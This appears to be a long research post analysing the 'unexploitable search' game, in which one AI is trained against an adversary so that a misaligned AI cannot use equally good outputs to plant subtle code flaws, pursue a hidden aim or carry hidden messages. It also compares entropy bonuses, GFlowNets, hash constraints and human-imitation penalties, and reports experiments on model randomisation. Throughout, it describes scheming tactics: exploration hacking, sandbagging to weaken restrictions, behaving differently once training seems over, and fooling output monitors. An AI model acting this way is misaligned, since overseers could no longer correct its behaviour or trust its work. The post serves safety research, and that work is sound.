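Randomness helps most when an attack takes many steps. Suppose an attack works only if 20 pieces of code all contain a matching weakness, and each piece has a flawed version and a clean one that earns the same reward. An AI that always picks the flawed version succeeds, but one that picks at random each time has a 1/2²⁰ chance of success, or about one in a million. If a single flaw is enough to cause a disaster, though, picking at random 20 times is almost certain to cause the disaster.

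### A secret reward or a hidden message

Let R(x, y), a number between 0 and 1, be the known reward for answering query x with output y. Finding the best possible answer is usually infeasible, so Pfau and Irving compare an AI with an agent A* whose average reward is near-optimal. A solution must keep the AI's average reward within some small ε of that agent's. They consider two ways a misaligned AI could use the freedom that remains:

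- It could optimise a secret second reward S.
- It could use its choice of output as an information channel, encoding extra bits z that have nothing to do with the query.

If a program has 20 lines that can each be written in two equally good ways, there are 2²⁰ equally good versions, so the choice of version can carry 20 hidden bits.

Pfau and Irving care mostly about the secret reward, but the channel has the advantage that its definition doesn't involve an unknown S. They say that blocking the channel would roughly block the secret reward too, because an AI that cannot make its outputs depend on hidden information should find it hard to optimise anything else. This is only roughly true because an AI could still serve its aim by inserting the same weakness into every answer, which transmits no information since the choice never varies.

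Blocking the secret reward does not block the channel either. Suppose the AI uses a secret number, which looks random to everyone else, to pick from a list of n answers. To an observer, every answer is equally likely, so the AI favours no aim. But an accomplice who has the list can work out the number from the answer. Pfau and Irving leave the channel out and design their game for the secret reward.

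### The game between Alice and Bob

Alice is the AI whose answers people will use, and Bob is her opponent. They play one game per query:

1. Bob sees the query and chooses a classifier E, a rule that labels every possible output as either "evil" or acceptable. He does not show it to Alice.
2. Alice produces an output y.
3. If E accepts y, Alice wins.
4. If E labels y evil, Bob must produce an output y′ that E accepts and that earns a similar reward. He wins if he can, and Alice wins if he can't.

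The answers that Bob's classifier labels "evil" need not be harmful. The designer does not know what Alice's hidden aim might be, so Bob is allowed to reject any kind of answer. If Alice predictably favours one kind, for whatever reason, Bob can choose a classifier that rejects it. Pfau and Irving credit David "Davidad" Dalrymple with the idea of controlling randomness through a game.

Step 4 protects the quality of the answers. If only one answer to a query is really good, Bob gains nothing by rejecting it, because he cannot produce another that scores as well. This requires "similar" to mean "at least about as good". If "similar" also excluded much better answers, Alice could give a useless answer and defeat a classifier that accepts only one excellent answer, because Bob would have no acceptable answer with an equally low reward.

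### The equilibrium with n equally good outputs

Suppose n outputs earn the full reward, and leave all others aside. Alice scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and gives output y with probability p(y). Her chance of winning is the total probability of the outputs that Bob's classifier accepts. Bob wants this total to be small, but he must accept at least one output or he loses at step 4. His best response is therefore to accept only the output that Alice is least likely to give. What she can guarantee is

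min_y p(y) ≤ 1/n

The n probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest can equal 1/n only if they are all equal. Alice's only optimal strategy is therefore to give every output with the same probability.

Let a(y) be the probability that Bob's classifier accepts y. These n probabilities add up to the average number of outputs he accepts, which is at least 1. So Bob accepts some output with probability at least 1/n, and Alice can always give that output. Bob can hold her to 1/n only if he always accepts a single output and chooses each of the n equally often. The game has value 1/n and only one equilibrium.

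Pfau and Irving state this equilibrium and sketch a proof. They write Bob's classifiers as 1[Y = yᵢ], which must mean that each classifier accepts only yᵢ. The notation could also be read as labelling only yᵢ evil, but then Bob would win only 1/n of the time.

The result is a game of hide-and-seek in which Bob hides the one acceptable output among n places and Alice gets one guess. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), which uses hide-and-seek to test language models, gives the hider's chance of winning at equilibrium as (n − 1)/n, which matches Alice's 1/n chance. Alice loses most games even when she plays perfectly, but the game's only purpose is to make her spread her answers evenly.

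### What an approximate equilibrium guarantees

Pfau and Irving do not calculate how close to equilibrium training has to bring Alice, but the answer follows from the definition of exploitability. Hers is

expl(p) = 1/n − min_y p(y)

The table gives some examples for n = 1,000.

| Alice's strategy | Probability of her least likely output | Probability of her most likely output | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
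| All outputs equally often | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| One favourite half the time, otherwise any output at random | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.0005 |
| All outputs except one, equally often | 0 | 0.001001 | 0.001 |
| Always the same output | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |

Alice loses only 1/n by always giving the same answer, so an ε-equilibrium doesn't constrain her at all if ε is 1/n or more. Exploitability also doesn't distinguish the strategies in the last two rows, although one is almost perfectly random and the other is not random at all.

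Smaller values of ε do constrain her. Every output must then have a probability of at least 1/n − ε, which leaves at most

1/n + (n − 1)ε

for her favourite. If ε is a tenth of 1/n, she can direct about a tenth of her answers. For the program with 2²⁰ equally good versions, keeping the favourite below about 1 percent requires an exploitability of around 10⁻⁸. Longer tasks are much worse, because *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* expects the number of valid solutions to grow exponentially with the length of the input.

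Increasing the score for a win does not solve this problem. If a win scored n instead of 1, always giving the same answer would have an exploitability of 1. But Alice would still win only about one game in n, so the players would need far more than n games to tell whether she was playing well.

Pfau and Irving acknowledge that an entropy bonus would produce the same equilibrium as their game if computation were unlimited, and they expect finding that equilibrium to be intractable in most cases. They hope the game will work better than an entropy bonus when Bob can choose only from a limited set of classifiers.

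### Coarser classifiers

One way to limit Bob is to have him write a short prompt. A base model, which is a language model not yet trained to follow instructions, then computes the probability of Alice's output with and without the prompt. If the prompt makes the output less likely, the classifier labels the output evil. For instance, the prompt "use only the standard library" should lower the probability of a program that imports other packages. Training is simpler because Alice and Bob don't need to hold a conversation.

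To see what coarser classifiers change, suppose they divide the n outputs into k groups and Bob can accept any one group. The argument for single outputs now applies to groups. The value is 1/k, and

expl(p) = 1/k − (probability of Alice's least likely group)

With ten groups, a policy that always answers from the same group has an exploitability of 0.1, however many outputs there are. A policy with an exploitability of 0.01 gives each group a probability of 9 to 19 percent.

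Prompts usually overlap, but a similar bound holds. If Bob has K classifiers and each accepts at least one good output, Alice can pick one such output for each classifier and choose among them at random. She then wins at least 1/K of the time, so the value v is at least 1/K. A strategy with exploitability ε must satisfy every classifier with probability at least v − ε. Pfau and Irving suggest that the prompts needed to describe all safety-relevant properties might grow only logarithmically with the length of the solution. With 1,024-bit solutions and 10-bit prompts, Bob has 1,024 classifiers, while there may be as many as 10³⁰⁸ solutions. If Alice's exploitability is below about 0.001, she must then satisfy every classifier some of the time.

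Even this may be hard to reach. The neural policy that Rudolph and colleagues tested in Abrupt Dark Hex had an exploitability of at least about 0.10, converted to the scale used here. With similar exploitability in this game, we could not rule out an Alice who always answers from one of ten groups. The two games are very different, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the accuracy required.

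Coarse classifiers also leave Alice free to choose within each group. If every group contains an output with the same weakness, she can pick a group at random, include the weakness every time and still have an exploitability of zero. Pfau and Irving see an advantage in ignoring some differences. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so no training is wasted on randomising names. But the names could still carry a hidden message. Pfau and Irving's argument assumes that short prompts can distinguish all harmful outputs.

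Classifiers that each test one yes-or-no property may not lead to much variety in Alice's outputs either. Suppose Bob can require any property or its opposite. Alice can then pick two outputs that differ in every property and toss a coin to choose between them. She passes each test exactly half the time, which is optimal, but she only uses two outputs.

Pfau and Irving also suggest limiting the players' computation directly, for example by allowing Bob only classifiers that a small circuit can compute. This might make the game easier to analyse, but they say it is unclear whether the game works well under computational and statistical limits.

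If Alice and Bob have the same misaligned aim, Bob could also avoid classifiers that would interfere with it, so training would never discourage Alice's harmful answers. This is a form of exploration hacking, in which an AI avoids trying actions so that training cannot reinforce them. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* suggests freezing one player and training the other further as a possible check for exploration hacking in general. If a retrained Bob starts winning much more often against a frozen Alice, the original Bob was not playing as well as he could. If he doesn't improve, that is weaker evidence that the original Bob was playing his best, because the retrained Bob may also be holding back.

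### Are half the outputs good?

Even at an exact equilibrium, Alice gives harmful outputs as often as they occur among outputs with equal reward. Pfau and Irving therefore begin with the weak goal that at most half of her outputs are bad. They make what they call the symmetric solutions assumption, that every bad output has a good output near it with a similar reward. From this they conclude that at least half of Alice's outputs are good at equilibrium.

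This conclusion requires each bad output to have its own good partner, but the assumption as stated allows many bad outputs to share one. If fixing any of nine flawed versions of a program gives the same clean version, the assumption holds, but uniform play produces the clean version only a tenth of the time. In general, if up to m bad outputs share each good one, uniform play is guaranteed to produce a good output only 1/(m + 1) of the time.

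Sharing is likely in Pfau and Irving's example, where a bad output is a good one with "one or more subtle flaws". A program with ten places where a flaw could go has 1,023 flawed versions and one clean version, so uniform play produces a good output about 0.1 percent of the time. Harmless variations, such as different comments, don't change this proportion if every version has the same number of them.

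The proportion may also be much better than half. Most ways of completing a simple task may be harmless, and the reward may already exclude many of the bad ones. Pfau said in the comments that he expects an ideal sampler, which produces each output with probability proportional to its reward, to be good almost all the time. This expectation concerns real tasks and does not follow from the symmetric solutions assumption.

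### The flipped-classifier objection

In the comments on *Unexploitable search*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the game could make a well-behaved AI worse. Suppose the designer manages to focus Bob's classifiers on harm. If Alice always gives good outputs, Bob can flip a classifier so that it accepts only the bad ones, and Alice loses. The game is then matching pennies:

| | Bob accepts good outputs | Bob accepts bad outputs |
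|---|---|---|
| Alice gives a good output | Alice wins | Bob wins |
| Alice gives a bad output | Bob wins | Alice wins |

At equilibrium, Alice gives bad outputs half the time, even if she would have given none without the training. Always giving good outputs has an exploitability of 1/2, the worst possible in this game. If the designer forbade Bob to flip his classifiers, Alice would win every game by giving good outputs, but a direct reward for good outputs would achieve the same result without an opponent. Greenblatt did not see how the approach could reduce bad outputs from half the time to almost none, and wrote that "the proposal feels sunk to me". He preferred to penalise the AI for departing from how people would do the task.

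Pfau first replied that if nearly all high-reward outputs are good, a policy that always produces good outputs is close to random play, while one that always produces bad outputs is far from it. Greenblatt answered that this argument relies on the fully random optimum, which the restricted classifiers were supposed to replace.

Pfau then argued that only a small share of Bob's classifiers would concern safety. If Alice is benign, Bob will mostly choose classifiers that test for structural features she rarely uses, such as whether a research proposal draws on a particular paper. If she pursues a hidden aim, he will choose classifiers that accept few of the outputs that serve it. Pfau also considers flipping less important than Greenblatt does, because Bob prefers narrow classifiers that are hard to satisfy, and because an output that triggers many different harm classifiers would be visibly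 bad and lose reward.

In the example with k groups, if b groups contain only bad outputs and the rest contain only good ones, Alice gives bad outputs b/k of the time at equilibrium. Greenblatt's case is b = 1 and k = 2, which gives a rate of 50 percent. With one bad group among 100, the rate falls to 1 percent. But if Bob can describe 50 kinds of backdoor as easily as 50 kinds of good code, the rate is 50 percent again. Narrower classifiers therefore help only if they divide the good outputs more finely than the bad ones.

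Pfau argues heuristically that at most a fraction v* of Alice's outputs can serve any one hidden aim, where v* is the value of the game. In the example, v* = 1/k, and the conclusion holds if all the outputs that serve the aim are in one group. It fails if they are spread across several groups, so he has to assume that different hidden aims are hard to satisfy together.

Pfau went on to distinguish three levels of safety requirement, from weakest to strongest.

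| Requirement | What Alice must do | What it requires of the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| No mode collapse | Cover almost all reasonable answers instead of repeating a few | Satisfying almost every classifier some of the time is enough for safety |
| Low correlation over side objectives | Avoid serving the same hidden aim across many queries | Spreading her outputs over all the harm classifiers is enough for safety |
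| High-stakes safety | Rarely give a harmful output of any kind | Far more classifiers accept only harmless outputs |

He thinks the first two requirements are fairly realistic, but doubts that the third holds for code backdoors when the classifiers are prompts. He accepts Greenblatt's objection on that point.

An AI can meet the middle requirement while giving only bad outputs. Suppose every answer contains a weakness that serves one of ten hidden aims, with the aim chosen independently at random for each answer. The chance that five answers all serve the same aim is 10 × (1/10)⁵, or one in 10,000. An attack that needs five weaknesses that serve the same aim will probably fail, but anyone who can use a single weakness will find one in every answer.

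### Proposed tests and their status

A reader asked how close the method was to restraining a mildly superhuman AI. Pfau replied that it would need empirical evidence and described an experiment in which researchers would train a model to imitate code with vulnerabilities, then train it on the game. He would be fairly confident in the method if the rate of vulnerabilities returned to its original level after a number of steps proportional to the number of flawed examples. The experiment would need to show whether the game had removed a hidden aim or only made the model's code more varied, since varied code can also contain fewer of the particular flaws the model was trained on.

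*UK AISI’s Alignment Team* asked for a formal definition of unexploitable search and for tests on datasets that combine a task with a hidden adversarial objective. It also outlined a general way to test alignment methods. A red team with limited compute gives a model misaligned goals, using any training method it chooses. Other researchers then apply the alignment method without knowing what the red team did, and measure how much bad behaviour remains.

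UK AISI later listed four open problems, for which it knew of no earlier work:

- designing a protocol in which a red team and a blue team test proposed solutions;
- testing whether existing methods, such as entropy bonuses and imitation penalties, already solve the problem;
- finding out how well a training loop would work in which one AI learns to get past an inspector and another repeatedly repairs the inspector;
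- writing a simple benchmark task that reveals when an AI is misusing free choices.

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks how to restrict an AI's solutions in the ways that matter for safety, since an AI could satisfy a naive restriction on the text by rewording its answer. It also asks whether it is possible to prove that an AI makes no use of its free choices, and how to stop an AI from underperforming to get its designers to restrict it too little. An AI could do this by hiding good answers, so that it seems to have fewer choices left than it does.

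Both lists belong to the Alignment Project, an international research fund that the institute launched in July 2025. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the fund's first grants, chosen from more than 800 applications, and put its total at £27 million. None of the three projects it describes is about unexploitable search. The closest is a Stanford project on a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. That project concerns which model the training produces, whereas Pfau and Irving are concerned with which answer a trained model gives. By August 2026, the fund had closed applications, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely that year.

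Pfau and Irving wrote in May 2025 that they would soon publish a possible evaluation protocol and datasets. As of early December 2026, neither they nor anyone else appears to have published experimental results for the game.

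## Other ways to force randomness, and whether language models can randomise

The Alice and Bob game is one of several ways to make an AI spread its answers over equally good outputs. The most direct alternative is to reward the AI for being random.

### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero for a policy that always gives the same output, and log₂ n bits for one that gives n outputs equally often. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds the policy's entropy H(π) to its expected reward, with a weight α:

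maximise Σ_y π(y)R(y) + αH(π)

The best policy gives each output y a probability proportional to exp(R(y)/α), so outputs with equal rewards are equally likely, as they are at the equilibrium of the Alice and Bob game.

This optimum is hard to find, and we can infer little from it about policies that fall short of it. *Unexploitable search* points out that such a policy can gain entropy from choices that don't affect safety. Suppose a program contains one security check, which the AI can write in a sound or a weak form, and 20 variables with two possible names each. All 2²¹ versions earn the same reward.

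| Policy | Entropy in bits | Programs with the weak check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed names, always the weak check | 0 | 100% |
| Random names, always the weak check | 20 | 100% |
| Fixed names, random check | 1 | 50% |
| Random names, random check | 21 | 50% |

A policy can get 20 of the 21 available bits of randomness by renaming variables, while every program it writes stays weak. Each bit adds about 0.69α to the score, so with α = 0.1, randomising the names adds 1.39 and randomising the check adds only 0.07. A policy that scores within 0.07 of the best possible may therefore still write the weak check every time.

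The weight α also has to shrink as tasks get longer. If one excellent output earns 1 and N mediocre ones earn 0.5 each, the optimal policy mostly gives mediocre outputs unless α is below 0.5/ln N. If the mediocre outputs differ in 1,000 free bits, that limit is about 0.0007, and randomising the check is then worth only 0.0005.

### GFlowNets

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, learn to sample outputs in proportion to their reward. They build each output in steps, and there may be several paths τ to the same output x. Training tries to satisfy the following condition on every path:

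Z · p_F(τ) = R(x) · p_B(τ | x)

Here p_F(τ) is the probability that the network follows the path, p_B divides the output's reward among the paths that lead to it, and Z is a learned estimate of the total reward. The probabilities of the paths to x add up to R(x)/Z, so the network produces x with that probability. The training loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, averaged over sampled paths.

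Half of the programs in the example have the weak check at the optimum. Pfau and Irving note that proportional sampling leaves no room for hidden information, since the reward alone determines how often each output appears. But the average reward can be low. If one output earns 1 and a million others earn 0.5, the network produces the best one about twice in a million tries. The designer can sharpen the reward by raising it to a power, and with the 25th power the best output appears 97 percent of the time.

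In practice, a GFlowNet can miss whole groups of good outputs, because an output that it never samples adds nothing to the loss. The usual remedy is to mix in some random steps during training. *Avoid What You Know* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail when good outputs lie in separate regions. Once the network has nearly settled on one region, sampling from its own policy is unlikely to reach the others, and so are random steps. On a test problem with two rings of high reward, the network put most of its probability on one ring and too little on the other.

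Two methods from 2025 train a second network to explore, and reward it partly for finding outputs on which a neural network makes large errors. Dall'Antonia and colleagues say these methods tend to waste samples on regions the main network has already learned. Their second network avoids any output that the main network already samples as often as its reward warrants, and samples the others according to reward. The main network then trains on outputs from both networks. Dall'Antonia and colleagues report that this finds varied high-reward outputs faster than earlier methods in peptide design, bit sequences and combinatorial problems.

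The second network has a role similar to Bob's, since it looks for whatever the first misses. However, it also explores by adding random steps to its own policy, so it may miss the same regions. These tests also provide little evidence about an AI that avoids some outputs on purpose. UK AISI's list of open problems includes testing GFlowNets and "diversity games" for unexploitable search.

### Random hash constraints

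In theoretical computer science, a standard way to force a random choice is to pick a random hash function, which turns each output into k random-looking bits, and accept only outputs whose hash is all zeros. About one output in 2ᵏ passes. The designer raises k until the average reward starts to fall. By then so few good outputs pass that the AI has almost no choice left, and the designer can use that value of k to estimate roughly how many good outputs the query has.

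This gives little protection until the hash has used up nearly all the free bits, including the harmless ones. In the program example, a 10-bit hash leaves about 1,000 weak versions, so the AI can always find one. A 20-bit hash leaves, on average, one weak version and one sound version. An AI that prefers the weak check can still use it for about 63 percent of hash functions. For about 23 percent, only sound versions pass, and for the other 14 percent, no version passes.

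Finding an output that passes a 20-bit hash takes about a million tries, and each further bit doubles the number. Pfau and Irving reject the method because the hash length, k, might have to be in the thousands of bits, since an AI could hide vulnerabilities across hundreds of lines of code by varying whitespace, comments or names. They say no efficient algorithm can satisfy so long a hash. Trial and error would take about 10³⁰¹ tries for 1,000 bits. A 30-bit hash is feasible, at about a billion tries, but would leave the AI free to choose the other 970 bits.

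### A penalty for departing from human imitation

Greenblatt's alternative to the Alice and Bob game is to penalise an AI for departing from what people would do. Let h(y) be the probability that a model trained to imitate people gives to output y. The objective is

maximise Σ_y π(y)R(y) − β KL(π, h)

and its solution is proportional to h(y) exp(R(y)/β). Among outputs with equal rewards, the AI therefore keeps the human proportions instead of choosing uniformly. If people would write the weak check in one program out of 1,000, so would the AI. Writing it every time would cost 6.9β, ten times what an entropy bonus of the same weight would charge.

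Greenblatt argues that this discourages actions that look highly unusual to humans, which probably often accompany misuse. *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, a write-up of his ideas, gives the example of an elaborate attempt to fool people combined with an attack on the AI that monitors the output. A person would almost never write such a text by chance. The penalty does much less to discourage ordinary mistakes. If people make a certain error in a fifth of their programs, an AI can make it every time for a penalty of only 1.6β.

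The penalty also depends on the imitating model being honest. A scheming model, which secretly pursues its own aims, might imitate people faithfully only when it believes it is in training. If the training texts are written entirely by people, the model can often distinguish them from texts that a model partly wrote. For example, it may struggle to write a function of exactly 100 lines but easily notice that a function isn't 100 lines long. A flaw in the imitation earlier in the text would reveal that no person wrote it, and the model could then give high probability to harmful continuations.

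Greenblatt's remedy is to let the AI start an answer and have people continue it from various points. The model trains on those continuations, so an AI-written beginning no longer shows that training is over. The write-up suggests having people write about 200 words at a time, and estimates that this costs less than ten times as much as collecting complete human answers. When the model serves as a reference for reinforcement learning, the pieces may have to be much shorter, because the AI's text is more obviously not human. Commenters pointed out that the procedure closely resembles DAgger, an older imitation learning method, which the write-up now acknowledges.

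Pfau at first objected that the penalty measures differences between individual actions, so it would have the same problems as an entropy bonus. Greenblatt replied that the penalty has these problems no more than the Alice and Bob game does. He also said he would not use an ordinary base model as the reference because it might be scheming or much less capable than people.

After looking at the write-up, Pfau said that Greenblatt's proposal differed from what he had assumed. He raised two other concerns: it requires people to keep supplying new continuations, and this becomes a bottleneck once AI exceeds human ability. He wants a method for AI systems that do AI research at the level of artificial general intelligence, and does not want to assume that such human data will be available for them. If capable people were cheaply available, he could imagine preferring Greenblatt's method. He would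 want to know how many demonstrations it needs, and how long it takes to remove a bad habit such as importing an insecure package at the start of a program.

The write-up partly answers the concern about human ability. It accepts that imitation alone cannot discover new ways of reasoning, and proposes using the imitating model in reinforcement learning to penalise outputs that people would rarely produce. The AI can then depart from human behaviour when the reward is large enough. For the AI to favour a brilliant idea that people would produce once in a million times, and that earns 1 more than the usual outputs, the penalty's weight β must be below about 0.07. But at that weight, a harmful output that is just as rare among people and earns the same reward becomes equally likely, because the penalty depends only on how unusual an output is.

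### Imitation in unfamiliar situations

Even an honest imitator may be a weak reference. Suppose people never take a certain harmful action, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 percent. An AI that takes the action 1 percent of the time then incurs no penalty.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that this problem is severe for an ideal Bayesian imitator. The imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Any hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event E happens, then predicts actions that nearly maximise an objective U. If the variant's program is Δ bits longer, it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Data from before E don't change their relative weights, so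 once E occurs, the AI can follow the variant indefinitely for a total penalty of at most about Δ bits.

The bound does not depend on how safely people behave. More human data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is extremely slow. They are mainly concerned with AIs that pursue a flawed reward too effectively, but the theorem covers every objective, so pursuing a secret aim with a short description would also incur only a small penalty.

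Greenblatt's procedure should reduce the problem, because people continue texts from situations that the AI has produced, but it can't cover events that have not yet happened. Real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, but when Cohen and colleagues trained one with such a penalty, it still exploited the fact that its reference model does not readily rule out simple behaviour. They call the result bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, but this currently requires too much computation.

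### Can language models choose a mix?

All of these methods train a policy to be random. Current language models are poor at randomising when a prompt calls for it. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested separately whether six models could choose a good mixed strategy and whether they could carry out one they were given. Three have downloadable weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning), and three are commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash).

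The first test was a version of matching pennies. The table shows the hypothetical prizes, Row's first and then Column's, in multiples of a base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Foster used k = 2, 4 and 8. At equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time whatever k is, because this makes Column's two actions equally good. Column plays Left with probability 1/k. A larger prize for Row should therefore change only Column's play.

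When k = 2, the two prizes always add up to 3, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. The versions with k = 4 and k = 8 are not, and their equilibrium strategies do not give the best worst-case guarantee. With k = 4, Row's equilibrium strategy guarantees an average of 1.5, while playing Top only a quarter of the time guarantees 1.75. Foster measures how much an opponent can gain above its own equilibrium payoff. For k = 4 and k = 8, this gain differs from the model's exploitability as defined for zero-sum games.

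Each decision took place in a new conversation. Foster varied the letters used for the actions and the order in which the prompt listed them. When the models reasoned before answering, all six responded to their own prize. As Row with k = 8, they chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies, compared with 96 percent of people in a 2001 experiment by Goeree and Holt. As Column, they chose Left between 0 and 47 percent of the time, compared with an equilibrium frequency of 12.5 percent.

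With k = 2, the models playing Row chose whichever action came first in the prompt at least 96 percent of the time. On average they chose each action about half the time, but only because Foster had reversed the order in half of the prompts.

Many of the models could derive a mixed equilibrium. Foster read a sample of replies for k = 4 and 8, including 48 from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku. In all 48, the model derived a mixed equilibrium, correctly in 45 cases, and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma noted that it would be flipping a coin at equilibrium, but wrote "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top. Gemini sometimes named Goeree and Holt in its reasoning, so it may have recognised the experiment. Foster cites similar findings by Silva (2025), in which models could state the equilibrium of matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors but failed to play it.

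### Can they carry one out?

In the second test, the model had no opponent and had to choose one letter with a stated probability, from 1 to 99 percent, and the other letter otherwise. When the models reasoned without a tool, four of them chose the more likely letter every time the probabilities were unequal, and the other two nearly always did. Reasoning raised Qwen's average error from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, did not make any of the three downloadable models match the stated probabilities.

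Showing the models their earlier choices made them predictable in a different way. When the target was one half, five models came close to it on average, but they switched letters between consecutive choices 80 to 99 percent of the time, so an opponent who saw one choice could usually predict the next. All 48 of Gemma's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter.

Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, and let them decide whether and how to use it. The table shows an opponent's average gain in the game, as a percentage of its equilibrium payoff, and the average error in the second test, in percentage points.

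| Model | Opponent's gain without tool | Opponent's gain with tool | Tool use in the game, k = 4 and 8 | Error without tool | Error with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 | −1.5 | 99% | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 | 3.7 | 85% | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5 | 3.9 | 62% | 18.4 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 | 6.6 | 62% | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1 | 11.1 | 7% | 17.6 | 0.9 |
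| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 | 13.7 | 94% | 18.7 | 1.0 |

With the tool, all six models matched the stated probabilities about as closely as perfect randomising would at these sample sizes. Even perfect randomising would give an average error of about 2.5 points for the commercial models and 1.3 for the others, which gave more replies.

The models still had trouble choosing the mix. When k was 4 or 8, Gemma rarely used the tool in the game and continued to play Top almost every time. Nemotron used the tool in most decisions but aimed for the wrong frequencies. With k = 8, it played Left 31 percent of the time as Column, which lets an opponent who always plays Top earn about 3.1 instead of 1.9. This error accounts for most of the 13.7 percent.

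The opponent in these calculations used half of the model's replies to each prompt to choose its action, then played that action against the other half. This keeps it from profiting from chance patterns in the first half, and it means the measured gain can be negative, as it was against Haiku. The gains against Haiku and Luna were not distinguishable from zero, but the samples were small, so an opponent who knew Luna's exact probabilities might still gain up to 18.5 percent.

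Foster also measured how often two copies of a model made the same choice when given the same prompt. Haiku's copies agreed in at least 90 percent of Row decisions without the tool and in about half with it. This agreement would help an attack that needs the same weakness in many pieces of code, since the copies would not have to communicate.

The experiment tested prompted models that had not been trained on the game. It doesn't show that training like Pfau and Irving's would fail, because training can change a model's probabilities directly. A random number tool would not be enough for Pfau and Irving's purpose either. In Foster's tests, the model had two options and could assign a range of numbers to each, but nobody has a list of all the equally good versions of a long program, so an AI that draws a random number still has to decide which versions to choose between.
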